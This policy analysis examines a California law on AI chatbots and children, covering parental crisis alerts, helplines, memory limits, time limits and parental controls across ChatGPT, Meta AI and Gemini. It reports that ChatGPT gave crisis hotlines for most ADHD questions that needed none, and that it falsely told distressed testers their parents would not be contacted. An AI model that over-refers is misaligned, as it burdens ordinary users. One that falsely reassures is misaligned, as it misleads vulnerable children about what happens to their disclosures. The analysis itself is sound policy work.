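A false alarm exposes a teenager's private conversation to a stranger and may frighten a parent. The teenager may never again tell the chatbot about feeling low, or may switch to a service that has no alerts. Some false alarms are still useful, because many of the 9,990 children in the example could be seriously unhappy without being about to harm themselves, and a parent might be glad to know. Even a correct alert may not help the child, but that is a separate question.

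Referring too often can also do harm. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the experts thought none of them needed one. A teenager who gets a hotline number after asking about concentration may stop reading such messages and miss one in a real crisis.

It makes sense to require stronger evidence for alerting a parent than for showing a child a helpline button. An unnecessary button only annoys the child for a moment, so a company can show it on fairly weak evidence. An unnecessary alert can do more damage, which justifies having a reviewer look more closely first, as long as the child already has the button during the review.

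### When the danger shows only across conversations

Some children in danger never write anything alarming in any one conversation. Suppose a 15-year-old asks on Monday who could look after her dog, on Wednesday for help writing a letter for her little brother to read when he is older, and on Friday whether people ever get over losing someone. Each request has an innocent explanation. A person who knew about all three would worry, but a chatbot without memory can assess only the request in the current conversation.

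The tests provide little evidence about this problem. Mock and colleagues ended their test conversations at 20 exchanges and did not try to reproduce long-term use. Most of the evidence on long conversations concerns signs spread across one chat, which are easier to detect because the chatbot can still see the earlier messages.

Under Adam's Law, a chatbot's memory is off by default for children, but the chaptered text that GovBuddy reproduces makes an exception for information "necessary to ensure the child's safety". An operator can therefore keep a warning sign from Monday's conversation and use it to detect danger in Friday's.

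A separate classifier may not need that exception. The definition of memory covers only a chatbot's "incorporation" of earlier conversations for use in future ones. If software reads a child's stored conversations and sends a flag to a reviewer, nothing from those conversations enters the child's next chat. The act's data rules also let an operator use a child's information to protect user safety.

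It is less clear how much information is "necessary". A short note that the child mentioned suicide on Monday, and how seriously, would surely qualify. But a company could argue for keeping much more, because almost anything in a child's life might affect her safety. If a court accepted that argument, the chatbot could keep a full emotional history of every child, and switching memory off would have very little effect.

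OpenAI argued in its letter to Newsom that memory helps ChatGPT recognize concerning patterns. That is sound, but it is a better argument for a safety record, which the law already allows, than for ordinary memory. A chatbot can notice that a girl has mentioned suicide three times this week without remembering her favorite band. The letter includes no figures on how much memory improves detection.

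In the alert test, the accounts had memory on, and only those with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects produced alerts. If that history caused the alerts, OpenAI's system can detect a pattern over time. But a child who has used ChatGPT only for homework and then discloses a crisis for the first time would have no such pattern.

A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can also do harm. Common Sense Media warned that chatbots use it to bring up sensitive subjects again, and that it can create a false sense of an ongoing therapeutic relationship. A teenager who was distressed one night but feels better the next day may not benefit from a chatbot that returns to the subject.

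This is the danger behind the act's guardrails for 16- and 17-year-olds, one of which stops memory from recalling earlier conversations on high-risk topics. That guardrail probably does not apply to safety information, which the act excludes from its definition of memory, so a chatbot could still connect two conversations about suicide. A company could satisfy both rules by storing these disclosures in a record for the detection system, separate from the chatbot's ordinary memory.

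A separate record would also be harder for a frightened child to erase. One of the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers described hearing voices and going three days without sleep, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT recommended speaking to an adult but replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory. OpenAI's monitoring software may have kept them, but if not, a single message had erased the warning. Children should be able to delete what a chatbot remembers about their friends or hobbies, but a recent sign of danger should be harder to delete.

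### Does the law discourage companies from looking?

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, the alert in the June draft depended on whether the child's account "shows a substantial risk". A court could have judged that by reading the conversations. The enacted duties depend on what the operator itself "determines", so a company might prefer not to reach a conclusion.

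The duty gives a company little reason to avoid looking for signs of danger, because showing a child a helpline button costs almost nothing. A bigger worry is that a plaintiff's lawyer could use the records. A classifier can leave a score and a time for every message it flags, and this evidence wouldn't exist if the company had never scored its conversations. The Raines already allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious their son's conversations were.

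Refusing to look for signs of danger would still be a poor strategy for an operator. SB 243 requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, so every operator needs some way to recognize them. Before launching a new chatbot for children, an operator must also assess the foreseeable harms and document what it has done to reduce them. A company that can detect suicidal messages well enough to answer them would struggle to explain to a jury why it chose not to detect them for any other purpose.

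Less obvious forms of avoidance are more likely. A company could set its threshold very high, define "imminent" as within the hour, or send every flag to a team too small to read them before morning. Each choice can be defended, so someone who sees only the number of alerts can't tell whether a company is being careful or evasive. A high threshold spares thousands of families a false alarm, as the example shows, and human review catches mistakes.

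The miss rate would be more revealing. A company could measure it by running its detector on conversations that clinicians have labeled and checking a sample of the conversations that the detector did not flag. The act's independent audits must describe how the operator tested its safeguards, which could include such tests. But the act doesn't require operators to publish how many children in danger their systems miss, or how long reviewers take to look at a flagged conversation.

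The California bill that proposed a "crisis interruption pause" would leave less to the company's judgment. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the pause would begin when the operator detected a second credible crisis expression within 72 hours, and the chatbot could not reply again until a human moderator had reviewed the expression and documented what to do. The company would still have to detect the expressions, but it couldn't put off the review once it had. The rule could require many moderators, and they would have to work quickly, because a teenager whose chatbot went silent at 2 a.m. would have the 988 number but might have nobody else to talk to until a moderator reached the case.

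## Does alerting a parent or offering a helpline protect the child?

If the home is safe, alerting a parent probably protects a child in imminent danger better than a helpline button does, because an alert can work even when the child refuses help. If a parent is dangerous, the helpline is better. The evidence for both judgments comes mainly from clinics, surveys and telephone crisis lines. It gives some indication of what parents and counselors can do for a suicidal teenager, but much less of how well a chatbot company can involve them.

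### Does the alert reach someone who can help?

Outsiders can't yet tell how often chatbot companies' alerts reach a parent. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, from August 2026, lists as unknown how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive, and how often the system fails to send an alert when it should. By October OpenAI had released its first report on teen use, as Chakarian noted in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026). Regular reports like this could settle these questions if they covered response times and missed alerts. They would be more useful for judging safety if they also covered whether parents read the alerts in time and what they did next, which a company could learn only by asking the parents.

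OpenAI's alerts take about three hours to start working on newly linked accounts. This delay is a problem because some parents will link accounts after something worries them that evening, and the alerts may not work until late that night.

Alerts also reach only families whose accounts stay linked, probably those with involved parents and teenagers who don't much mind being linked. Those parents are more likely than most to respond well to an alert, but also more likely to know already that something is wrong.

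School monitoring software, a close parallel, scans what students write on school accounts and alerts adults to possible danger. If a short story triggers an alert, a counselor can usually clear things up by talking to the student. If the danger is real, the counselor can ask about the family before calling home. A chatbot company that alerts a parent skips that conversation, so it has to tell fiction from danger using the text alone. OpenAI faces the same difficulty with violence. In July 2026, it began alerting parents to accounts banned for violent activity and said the alerts were not meant to cover fictional writing, gaming, news discussion or general anger.

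School alerts go through a trained adult, so a false alarm there may do less damage than one sent straight to a parent's phone at night. Good results from a school system therefore wouldn't show that a chatbot company's alerts work.

### Does a parent's response reduce the risk?

Unlike a helpline counselor, a parent can stay in the room overnight, lock away anything dangerous, and take the child to a hospital. Clinicians commonly ask parents to do these things after a teenager's crisis, because an acute crisis often passes. But in a clinic, a professional explains what to do and answers the parent's questions, while an alert may be a single line sent to someone who had no idea anything was wrong. A mother who gets it at midnight might ask her son if he is all right, hear him say yes, and go back to bed. Evidence from clinics about making homes safer therefore supports alerts only to the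 extent that they tell parents what to do.

The value of an alert also depends on whether anyone already knows the child is suicidal. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* (Brausch, Kalgren and Howd, 2024) covers 100 adolescent inpatients with an average age of 14.6. Three-quarters had told someone about suicidal thoughts, and about 84% had told someone about a suicide attempt. Inpatients are a poor guide to other teenagers, though, because teenagers often get to a hospital by telling someone.

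For *Characterizing Silence*, Spears, Shin and Cha (2025) recruited 154 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behavior, using Instagram advertisements rather than hospitals. They did not require parental consent, since a study that does will miss many teenagers whose parents don't know. About 28% had told no family member or peer, but the researchers had excluded 30 teenagers who had told everyone in their lives. Including them lowers the figure to about 23%.

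The teenagers who had told nobody tended to have more frequent suicidal thoughts than the others. They also tended to be closer to the person they usually confided in, who was a parent for about a third of the whole sample. A parent therefore can't assume that a child would tell them just because they have a good relationship. An alert could do the most good when a child is close to a parent but hasn't told them, because the parent has no other way of finding out.

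Earlier research cited by Spears and colleagues links keeping silent with supportive people to a higher risk of later suicidal thoughts and attempts. This is only a correlation, and more desperate teenagers may also be more secretive. The teenagers in this research also chose whether to speak. A girl who decides to tell her father can choose when and how to do it, and she has probably judged that he will take it well. An alert takes those choices away, so it may help her less than telling him herself would.

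### Does the prospect of an alert stop children from speaking?

Fear that their parents will find out keeps some young people away from clinics. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of minors, describes patients who became more reluctant to seek care because they worried that a doctor would tell their parents about contraception, sex or drug use. Some went without care.

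Many young people also hide suicidal thoughts from professionals. *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional. Spears and colleagues report that 39% had never told the professional about these thoughts. In the Australian study and one other, common barriers to telling were fears of losing autonomy, being hospitalized, and having parents informed. Many of the Australians were adults, so the fear of parents being informed may be stronger in a 14-year-old.

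Fear of an alert is only one reason teenagers stay silent, however. Spears and colleagues asked teenagers why they had not told the person they usually confided in. On a scale from 0 to 4, the teenagers gave an average rating of 2.64 to wanting to handle things alone, 2.41 to fear of a negative reaction, and 1.49 to resistance to intervention. These averages can't show how much the prospect of an alert matters, because the researchers dropped the most relevant item, about not wanting the confidant to tell someone else, after it didn't fit statistically with the others.

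All of this evidence concerns confiding in people rather than chatbots. A teenager may find it easier to type something to a chatbot than to say it to a therapist, but can also switch to another chatbot in seconds if the first one might tell a parent. Some teenagers won't know that alerts exist. *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, by BrightCanary, which sells parental monitoring, reports that ChatGPT told a distressed tester that nobody would contact her parents. ChatGPT told one of the institute's testers the same thing. This false reassurance may keep a teenager talking, but if her parents are then alerted, she has good reason never to confide in a chatbot again.

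Telling children when their parents will be notified may do less harm than companies fear. According to *A Matter of Trust*, even brief conversations about confidentiality seem to make adolescents more willing to disclose sensitive information to mental health providers. Young patients tend to be unsure what a doctor may tell their parents, and the doctor can explain. The warning that Adam's Law requires is much vaguer than such an explanation. A boy who reads it could reasonably conclude that his mother will hear about a drunken party, and so not mention the despair that followed it. A company would do better to add a plain account of when it contacts parents.

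#### How much silence would cancel the benefit?

Suppose that 100 children with linked accounts are in imminent danger. If they were offered only a helpline button, 20 would press it and reach a counselor. If their parents were alerted instead, 50 would get help from a parent. If children are equally likely to press the button whether or not a parent helps, doing both would reach 60 children, because 10 of the 50 without a parent's help would press the button.

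If the prospect of alerts stopped a third of these children from saying anything the company could detect, the company would still reach 40, twice as many as with the button alone. Alerts would have to silence more than two-thirds of the children before the button alone reached more.

That changes if the alerts are unreliable. If they bring a helpful parent to only 10 children, doing both reaches 28, and the gain disappears if slightly more than a quarter of the children stay silent because of the alerts. An unreliable alert system could therefore be worse than none, because children may fear alerts that usually fail as much as alerts that work.

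These numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm an alert can do in a dangerous home. They also cover only children in imminent danger, though silence harms many others, such as a girl who is miserable but not in imminent danger and would have taken a chatbot's advice to see the school counselor.

### Does a helpline help young people?

The evidence on 988 is based on larger numbers, but it doesn't come from testing a button in a chatbot. In April 2026, *JAMA* published a research letter by Patel, Liu and Jena on suicide deaths since July 2022, when 988 replaced a ten-digit number. They used death records from 1999 onward to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide if earlier trends had continued. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 deaths by the end of 2024, 11% fewer than the 39,901 projected.

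In the researchers' checks, suicide deaths among people 65 and over, who use the line less, were only 4.5% below expectations. Deaths from cancer, which a crisis line shouldn't affect, didn't change significantly. Suicide among young people showed no similar fall in England, which had no comparable change to its crisis lines.

The comparison between states is less impressive than it looks.

| | Rise in monthly answered calls | Suicide deaths compared with projection |
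|---|---|---|
| Ten states with the largest increases | 146% | 18.2% lower |
| Ten states with the smallest increases | 24% | 10.6% lower |

Deaths fell further in states where calls rose more, as we would expect if the helpline saves lives. But they also fell by more than 10% in states where calls barely rose. Extending a straight line through the two groups gives a fall of about 9% in a state with no increase in calls. Two points are a weak basis for a line, and 988 also brought over $1.5 billion for crisis centers, which might have improved the quality of calls as well as increasing their number. Still, something other than extra calls probably explains a good part of the 11% fall.

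In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University, notes that states where more people use 988 may also invest more in suicide prevention generally, which makes the hotline's own effect hard to isolate. The letter also warns against drawing firm causal conclusions.

Some advocates have overstated the evidence. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) promotes an Oregon law that requires companion apps to connect teenagers in crisis to human care. It quotes a claim that the research "makes clear" that connecting to 988 reduces the risk of suicide. The study doesn't show that, especially for children, because it covers everyone from 15 to 34 as one group.

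#### From the button to a counselor

*A Qualitative Investigation of Preparedness for the Launch of 988* summarizes earlier research which found that crisis lines could reduce callers' distress and suicidality, and that many callers followed up on the referrals they received. But these people had already decided to call, whereas a child who is shown a helpline button still has to press it, wait for an answer and tell a stranger what is wrong.

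The most important missing number for the helpline option is the share of children who contact a helpline after being referred to one. Companies are well placed to measure at least how many press the button. SB 243's annual reports won't supply this number, because they will count the referrals that operators issue, not the ones that users follow. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. One case can't give a rate, but it shows how little a referral may do for a teenager who doesn't want to use it.

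A child who turned to a chatbot may also be harder than average to persuade to contact a helpline. In a survey of adults under 50, Ueda-Ballmer found that far more people named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support. Many respondents in another survey worried that contacting 988 could lead to forced hospitalization, although a 2024 white paper found that involuntary rescues are rare. Teenagers may differ, but a company could reasonably expect some to share this fear. A sentence beside the helpline button explaining what happens on a call might help.

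The chatbot also has to offer the helpline. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT did so less often after its teen mode launched. A helpline button that the company's software displays separately would not depend on what the model writes.

A helpline can help a teenager only if someone answers. According to the *JAMA* letter, funding is too low to meet estimated demand in nearly half of US states. Adam's Law could send more teenagers to crisis centers from July 2027, but it appropriates no money for the centers.

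### A parent's need to know

Bereaved parents make the case for alerts most directly. Laura Reiley, whose adult daughter died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, says in WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple* that nobody had thought her daughter was at risk and that her daughter had told the family she wasn't. Adam's Law would not have covered her, because she was an adult. But a 16-year-old can also tell a parent that everything is fine, and the parent then has little else to go on. If a company knows that the child is at risk, it is hard to defend not telling the parent.

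Some parents of living children have the same worry. *Parents' understanding and motivation to take part in a randomized controlled trial* reports interviews with parents about an adolescent mental health study. One mother objected that the researchers would not tell her what her 16-year-old son had said to them. She thought he was doing well but feared he was only "hiding it better from me", and said she would blame the researchers if he died. Only four parents raised confidentiality, and one of them found taking part acceptable because of it.

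The researchers in that trial would have broken confidentiality over a specific safety concern. Many clinics also keep conversations private until someone's life is in danger. A parent and a privacy advocate could both accept this rule for chatbots. A 17-year-old has a real interest in thinking about her life without her parents reading along, but that interest is weakest when she plans to kill herself that night. It is harder to agree about lesser dangers, which the law leaves to companies, and about homes where telling a parent would make things worse.

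### Does the exception protect children in unsafe homes?

Alerting a parent can put some teenagers at risk. *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents* surveyed adolescent men who have sex with men about joining trials of HIV-prevention drugs. More than half worried that taking a daily pill would lead their parents to question them about sex. The more concerned they were about confidentiality, the less willing they were to take part (correlation −0.45). One expected to "most likely be disowned" if his family found out. The survey didn't ask about crisis alerts, but a teenager with that fear would have the same reason to avoid a chatbot that might contact his parents.

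The law's exception lets an operator withhold an alert that risks serious harm to the child. This works well if the child has just described the danger. If the child described it three weeks ago, the exception works only if the operator kept a record. If the child has never mentioned it, the operator has no basis for withholding the alert, because a conversation about exams and loneliness looks much the same whether or not a parent is violent.

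Asking the child whether it is safe to contact the parent would identify many of these cases. It would also let a teenager with loving parents block the alert by saying no. A company could accept that, since the helpline is still available, but it would then lose the alert's main advantage for the children who most want to be left alone.

Sexuality and gender identity are harder to handle, because an alert can expose them without mentioning them. OpenAI sensibly limits what its alerts reveal, but a father who learns that his son is suicidal will want to know why, and may search the boy's phone. He may also request the conversations from the company, which has to preserve the relevant ones once it has sent an alert. An operator deciding whether an alert risks serious harm should therefore also consider that even a carefully worded one could lead to the parent getting the transcript.

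It is unclear whether being outed counts as serious harm. It surely should if a boy's parents would throw him out, and it probably doesn't if he only dreads an awkward conversation, but a chatbot company can rarely tell which is true. Withholding the alert whenever a suicidal teenager mentions being gay would protect the first boy from being outed, but the second boy's parents wouldn't be alerted when they might have saved him.

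The 988 helpline also offers LGBTQ+ young people less than it used to. In July 2025, the Trump administration ended the line's specialized service for this group, who had accounted for about 10% of its contacts, according to AJMC. They can still reach an ordinary 988 counselor, but can no longer press 3 for one trained to support them.

The exception deals fairly well with dangers the operator knows about but can't do much about the rest. To find more of them, an operator has to learn a good deal about a child's family.

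### When is each option likely to fail?

| Situation | Alert to a parent | Direct helpline connection |
|---|---|---|
| The child has no linked account | Unavailable | Available |
| The child refuses help | Can still work | Fails unless the child relents |
| The parent is asleep or away | Fails until the parent sees it | Works if a counselor answers |
| The child is afraid of a parent and has said so | The operator should withhold it | Available, and the safer choice |
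| The child is afraid of a parent and has not said so | May increase the danger | Available, and the safer choice |
| The child fears hospitalization | Can work, but the child may resist | The child may not press the button |

Parental alerts and helplines mostly fail in different situations, so a company that uses both covers far more children than a company that uses only one. Teenagers who won't contact a helpline may be in the greatest danger, and offering only a helpline leaves them out. An alert alone doesn't help a child while the parent is away from their phone. On this evidence, the law's requirement of "at least one" is hard to justify for a child with a linked account and no sign of trouble at home.

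Neither option helps if the child refuses to contact a helpline and the parent can't be reached. Fox News' *ChatGPT may alert police suicidal teens* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called it "very reasonable" to contact the authorities in such cases when a young person talks seriously about suicide. Adam's Law doesn't require this. Sending police could save a child's life, but some people already avoid 988 because they fear police will come, and this would confirm that fear. A company would therefore want to be very sure that police were needed.

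A company could sometimes alert another adult instead of a parent. A girl who is afraid of her father may trust an aunt or a grandmother, and OpenAI already lets adult ChatGPT users name someone to be notified. Under Adam's Law, an alert to the aunt would not count as either of the two options unless she is the girl's legal guardian. A company that offered this alert would still have to provide the helpline connection.

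## What must companies change in their products and parental controls?

Adam's Law will probably change the default settings of ChatGPT and Meta AI more than their crisis features, because both already alert linked parents to signs of suicide or self-harm. ChatGPT normally has memory on for teenagers, and OpenAI lists no limit on how long they can chat. From July 1, 2027, companies must by default turn off memory and push notifications for child users and limit them to one hour per session and two hours per day. Companies must also promote their parental controls. By January 1, 2028, they must test with children and parents whether people can find and use the safety features.

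### How current products compare

The table shows three general-purpose assistants as of late 2026. "Unknown" means unconfirmed, so the feature may still exist.

| Feature in the law | ChatGPT | Meta AI | Google's Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked parent account | Present | Present | Present for under-13s; unknown for teenagers |
| Crisis alert to a parent | Present | Present | Unknown |
| Direct helpline connection | Present | Referral present; direct connection unknown | Present |
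| Telling the child that a parent may be alerted | On a help page; unknown in the app | Unknown | Unknown |
| Memory off by default | Absent: normally on | Unknown | Unknown |
| Push notifications off by default | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Session and daily limits by default | None listed; optional quiet hours | Unknown; optional daily limit per app | Unknown; optional screen-time limits |
| Settings only a parent can change | Partial: only while accounts are linked | Unknown | Partial: access for under-13s |

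It is unknown whether Character.AI, Snapchat's My AI and xAI's Grok have any of these features, except that a PIN protects the restrictions in Grok's Kids Mode.

#### Crisis features

When OpenAI's systems detect possible distress, ChatGPT may show a small message such as "Help is available". OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes one-click access to local helplines, which would probably satisfy the law's helpline option. But OpenAI calls the message a gentle check-in, and a child in immediate danger could overlook it.

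Gemini's version looks harder to miss. Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes a "one-touch" interface that lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis hotline. The option stays visible for the rest of the conversation.

Meta AI directs teenagers to helplines and encourages them to contact a trusted adult. In July, Meta (2026) began alerting parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the US. An AI system flags conversations, and a person reviews each one before Meta sends an alert. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent and includes expert advice on how to talk to the child. This goes further than Adam's Law, which lets a company offer a helpline connection instead of alerting a parent to an imminent threat. But for children without a linked parent, Meta will need a direct helpline connection if it doesn't already have one.

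Neither Meta's announcement nor OpenAI's help page on parental controls mentions checking whether a parent is dangerous. A company that relies on alerts to parents to comply with the law will need such a check. The check matters more at Meta, which sends alerts even in doubtful cases.

Adam's Law does not require companies to contact emergency services, but Meta is also building a way to do so when a conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made over 19,000 referrals worldwide in the previous year.

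#### Memory and time limits

The biggest change for ChatGPT will probably be to its default memory setting. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists saved memories as on by default where available, though they may be off in some regions. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, argues that memory lets teenagers continue long projects without starting over. The law allows memory to be on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, with conditions, but it must be off by default for a 15-year-old. OpenAI will therefore need different defaults for younger and older teenagers, or the stricter default for both.

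ChatGPT's quiet hours, which are off by default, block access at times a parent chooses. They don't limit how long a child chats outside those times, so a parent who blocks 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. still leaves 15 hours a day open.

Meta's time limits don't measure what the law requires. Mosseri and Wang (2025) explain in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents can limit app use to as little as 15 minutes a day, including time spent talking to AI. A two-hour limit on Instagram is stricter than the law in one way, because time spent scrolling through photos also counts toward it. But a child who reaches the limit might keep chatting in the separate Meta AI app. To comply, Meta will have to add up a child's chat time across all of its apps.

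*Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta extended its parental tools to the Meta AI app in October 2026. Parents can monitor and restrict their teenagers' activity in the app, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026).

Parents can set screen-time limits and downtime for Gemini through Family Link, Google's tool for supervising a child's account and devices, according to Google's *A family guide to online safety in 2026*. These limits are also optional.

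#### Who controls the settings

Google requires a parent to turn Gemini on before a child under 13 can use it with a supervised account, and the parent can turn it off again at any time. Adam's Law requires an off switch like this for children up to 15. OpenAI lists no such switch for ChatGPT. A parent could block ChatGPT for most of the day by setting several periods of quiet hours, but the teenager can undo that by unlinking the accounts.

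While the accounts are linked, a teenager can't change the settings the parent manages. Unlinking removes at least some of the parent's restrictions. For example, if a parent has turned off ChatGPT's Health feature, which can connect to a child's health data, unlinking makes it available again. O'Leary describes ChatGPT's teen protections as part of a baseline that users can't turn off, but that baseline doesn't include every setting a parent has chosen.

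The law requires defaults that only a parent can change, but some safeguards are stricter because nobody in the family can change them. Google's *6 takeaways from our “Growing Up in the Digital Age” Summit* describes safeguards for Gemini users under 18 that "cannot be turned off". They include having Gemini avoid claiming to be human or using language that simulates intimacy.

#### Topics instead of transcripts

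Meta also has a feature that Adam's Law doesn't require. Meta says on its help page that supervising parents can see up to ten topics that their teenager asked Meta AI about in the past week, but not the messages. The teenager can see the same list. According to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), a topic appears even if Meta AI declined to answer the question.

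The categories are very broad, which protects privacy. "Relationships" covers friendships, families, couples and self-identity, so a question about coming out may get the same label as one about an argument with a sister. But parents can't learn much about danger from the list. A question about feeling hopeless and one about a sprained ankle could both appear as "Health and Well-being".

### A 15-year-old signs up

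Suppose a 15-year-old boy in Fresno installs ChatGPT on his own phone in August 2027, when the main duties are in force.

#### The age signal and the first screens

When he opens the app, his phone reports that he is in the 13-to-15 bracket, and OpenAI has to treat him as a child. He doesn't need to show an ID or take a selfie.

If he had used his mother's phone, the signal would probably have been wrong. OpenAI's own age prediction might still have caught the mistake. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it uses evidence such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. A new account provides little of this evidence, so he might have had adult settings for some time.

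OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes an existing introduction for teenagers that covers ChatGPT's learning and safety features. From July 2027, the disclosures in a company's safeguards must use clear language that a child is likely to notice and understand. The introduction would be a good place to explain that ChatGPT won't remember earlier conversations and that children can use it for only two hours a day, since they may otherwise think the app is broken.

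#### Linking a parent

In his first week he runs out of time while studying, so he asks his mother to link her account. Under OpenAI's current design, either of them can send the invitation by phone number or email, and the other must accept it.

The company must tell a child whose account is linked to a parent's that the parent may be notified of risks to his safety or well-being. It should do so before he sends or accepts the invitation to link accounts, while he can still change his mind. The parent and child should also know that OpenAI's alerts can take a few hours to start working after the accounts are linked.

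A teenager can currently link to only one parent at a time. If a boy's parents live apart and he links to his father, his mother won't get an alert. If he later becomes afraid of his father, the company has no other linked parent to contact. The act doesn't require companies to let both parents link, but allowing it would be useful.

His mother can now adjust the four defaults. The company could show her each setting separately or give her a large button that unlocks everything. The button is quicker, but she might turn on memory and notifications when she only wanted to give him a third hour. If the design misled many parents this way, it could violate the ban on dark patterns.

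#### The one-hour limit

The following week he is still working on a history essay as the hour runs out. A warning ten minutes before the end would let him save his work, though the act doesn't require one. The closing message can tell him to take a break, but having the chatbot urge him to come straight back is risky, because companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from suggesting that a child needs to return frequently.

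OpenAI also has to decide what counts toward the daily limit, which covers time that a child spends "chatting". ChatGPT Work, a feature that can run code and browse websites, might spend 40 minutes on a task while the child eats dinner. A simple timer might count those 40 minutes even though the child is hardly chatting.

The act doesn't specify when a new day begins, either. If the limit resets at midnight, he could chat from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. with only short breaks between sessions, using two days' allowance in one night. Resetting it at 4 a.m. would prevent this.

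#### The crisis screen

One night, with two minutes left in his hour on ChatGPT, he writes that he is going to end his life. OpenAI finds the threat credible and imminent. ChatGPT shows him a button for 988, and the company alerts his mother and tells him it is doing so.

The act doesn't specify what should happen next. Locking him out completely would end the conversation when he may most need help. Meta says it is using advice from more than 75 clinicians to improve how its chatbot handles such conversations, including by not ending them too abruptly. Letting the chat continue would be kinder, but it would break the one-hour limit if the act is read literally, because only a parent can change that limit. Teenagers might also learn that mentioning suicide gets them more time.

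A better design would replace the chat with a crisis screen with no chatbot. It could show a short message, the 988 button and a button to call his mother, and stay open as long as he needs it. Time on this screen shouldn't count toward his limit, because he isn't chatting. Gemini's helpline option lasts for the rest of the conversation, so to work in this case it would have to stay available after the conversation ends.

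That screen may still not help a boy who refuses to call anyone but would have kept typing. A company could reasonably let him finish the conversation, and a prosecutor seems very unlikely to seek a penalty for those extra minutes.

### Promoting the controls and testing them

Section 21812 requires operators to "actively promote" their parental controls through reasonable methods, including reminders, updates and tutorials. A help page that parents have to find for themselves probably wouldn't be enough. The act doesn't specify how often companies must remind parents or what share of families they must reach.

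The parents who most need a reminder, those who haven't linked an account, are also the hardest to contact. The company may have no address for them, and a teenager who doesn't want supervision is unlikely to pass on the message. Companies could advertise the controls in app stores, work with schools, or write to whoever pays for the subscription. They could also mention linking when a child reaches the time limit, because the child then has a reason to ask a parent.

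A company that promotes parental controls too aggressively may violate the ban on dark patterns, which protects children's choices as well as parents'. For example, the company may be using a dark pattern if a girl who is afraid of her father has to dismiss a full-screen request to link his account every time she opens the app. A reminder that she can dismiss once and find again in the settings would be safer.

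An operator's interface must also let children and parents "reasonably locate, understand, and use" the protections. OpenAI lets parents ask ChatGPT to change some of a linked teenager's settings, then approve or reject the change. This helps parents who don't know which menu to open, but they can change quiet hours only in the settings.

By January 1, 2028, and every two years after that, each operator that admits children must test its interface with "representative samples of child users and parents". It must also document its design decisions about the safety features. The June draft required tests every year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The rules on default settings and crisis features take effect six months before the first testing deadline, so a company could legally launch these features untested and learn only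 later that parents can't find them.

The act sets no sample size or pass mark for the test, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results. A sound test would include parents who have never used the controls, families who speak little English, and children of different ages. A test with only 12 employees and their children would not be representative. The company could ask parents to link an account and cut the daily limit to 30 minutes, then measure how many succeed without help. It could also ask children to find the helpline after a session has ended, using a fictional scenario so that nobody has to describe a real crisis.

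Parents should also see a sample alert during the test. The alert should not pass if it is easy to find but leaves a frightened parent with no idea what to do.

### How many families use parental controls?

There is very little public evidence on how many parents use AI controls. TechRound, a British news site, reports Meta's statement that the number of US teenagers using its supervision tools more than doubled in a year. Without a starting figure, this could mean a rise from 2% of teenagers to 5%, or from 30% to 65%. The claim also covers supervision in general, and a parent who links an account may never look at the AI settings.

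For ChatGPT, the Youth AI Safety Institute listed the number of linked families as unknown in August 2026.

The locked defaults may lead more parents to link their accounts to their children's. They also give companies a commercial reason to promote their controls, since a linked parent can remove limits that the company can't. The number of linked accounts could therefore rise while many children end up with weaker protection than the defaults provide. It would be more useful to know the share of children with a linked parent, and how many of those parents tighten or loosen each setting.

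### A child mode, protections for everyone, or no children

A company can build a separate mode for children, give every user the children's protections, or keep children out. OpenAI, Meta and Google have protections that apply only to younger users, and Meta has also barred teenagers from one of its products.

#### A separate child mode

ChatGPT for Teens takes this approach. According to OpenAI's help page, it turns on automatically when a user's stated, verified or predicted age is under 18. Meta similarly applies its teen protections to users it suspects are under 18, even if they claim to be adults.

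This option keeps the product useful to both groups. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI wrote that in any given week, almost 90% of ChatGPT's teenage users go to it to learn, find information, build skills or get things done. The figure suggests that excluding teenagers would deprive many of them of a useful tool. It doesn't show that their use is harmless, because the same teenagers may also use ChatGPT for company.

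Sorting users by age also creates problems for adults. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can keep using the teen version or prove their age to Persona, an outside company that may ask for a selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes these within seven days, but some adults will reasonably object to providing them. Children whom the system mistakes for adults lose their protections. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems make mistakes.

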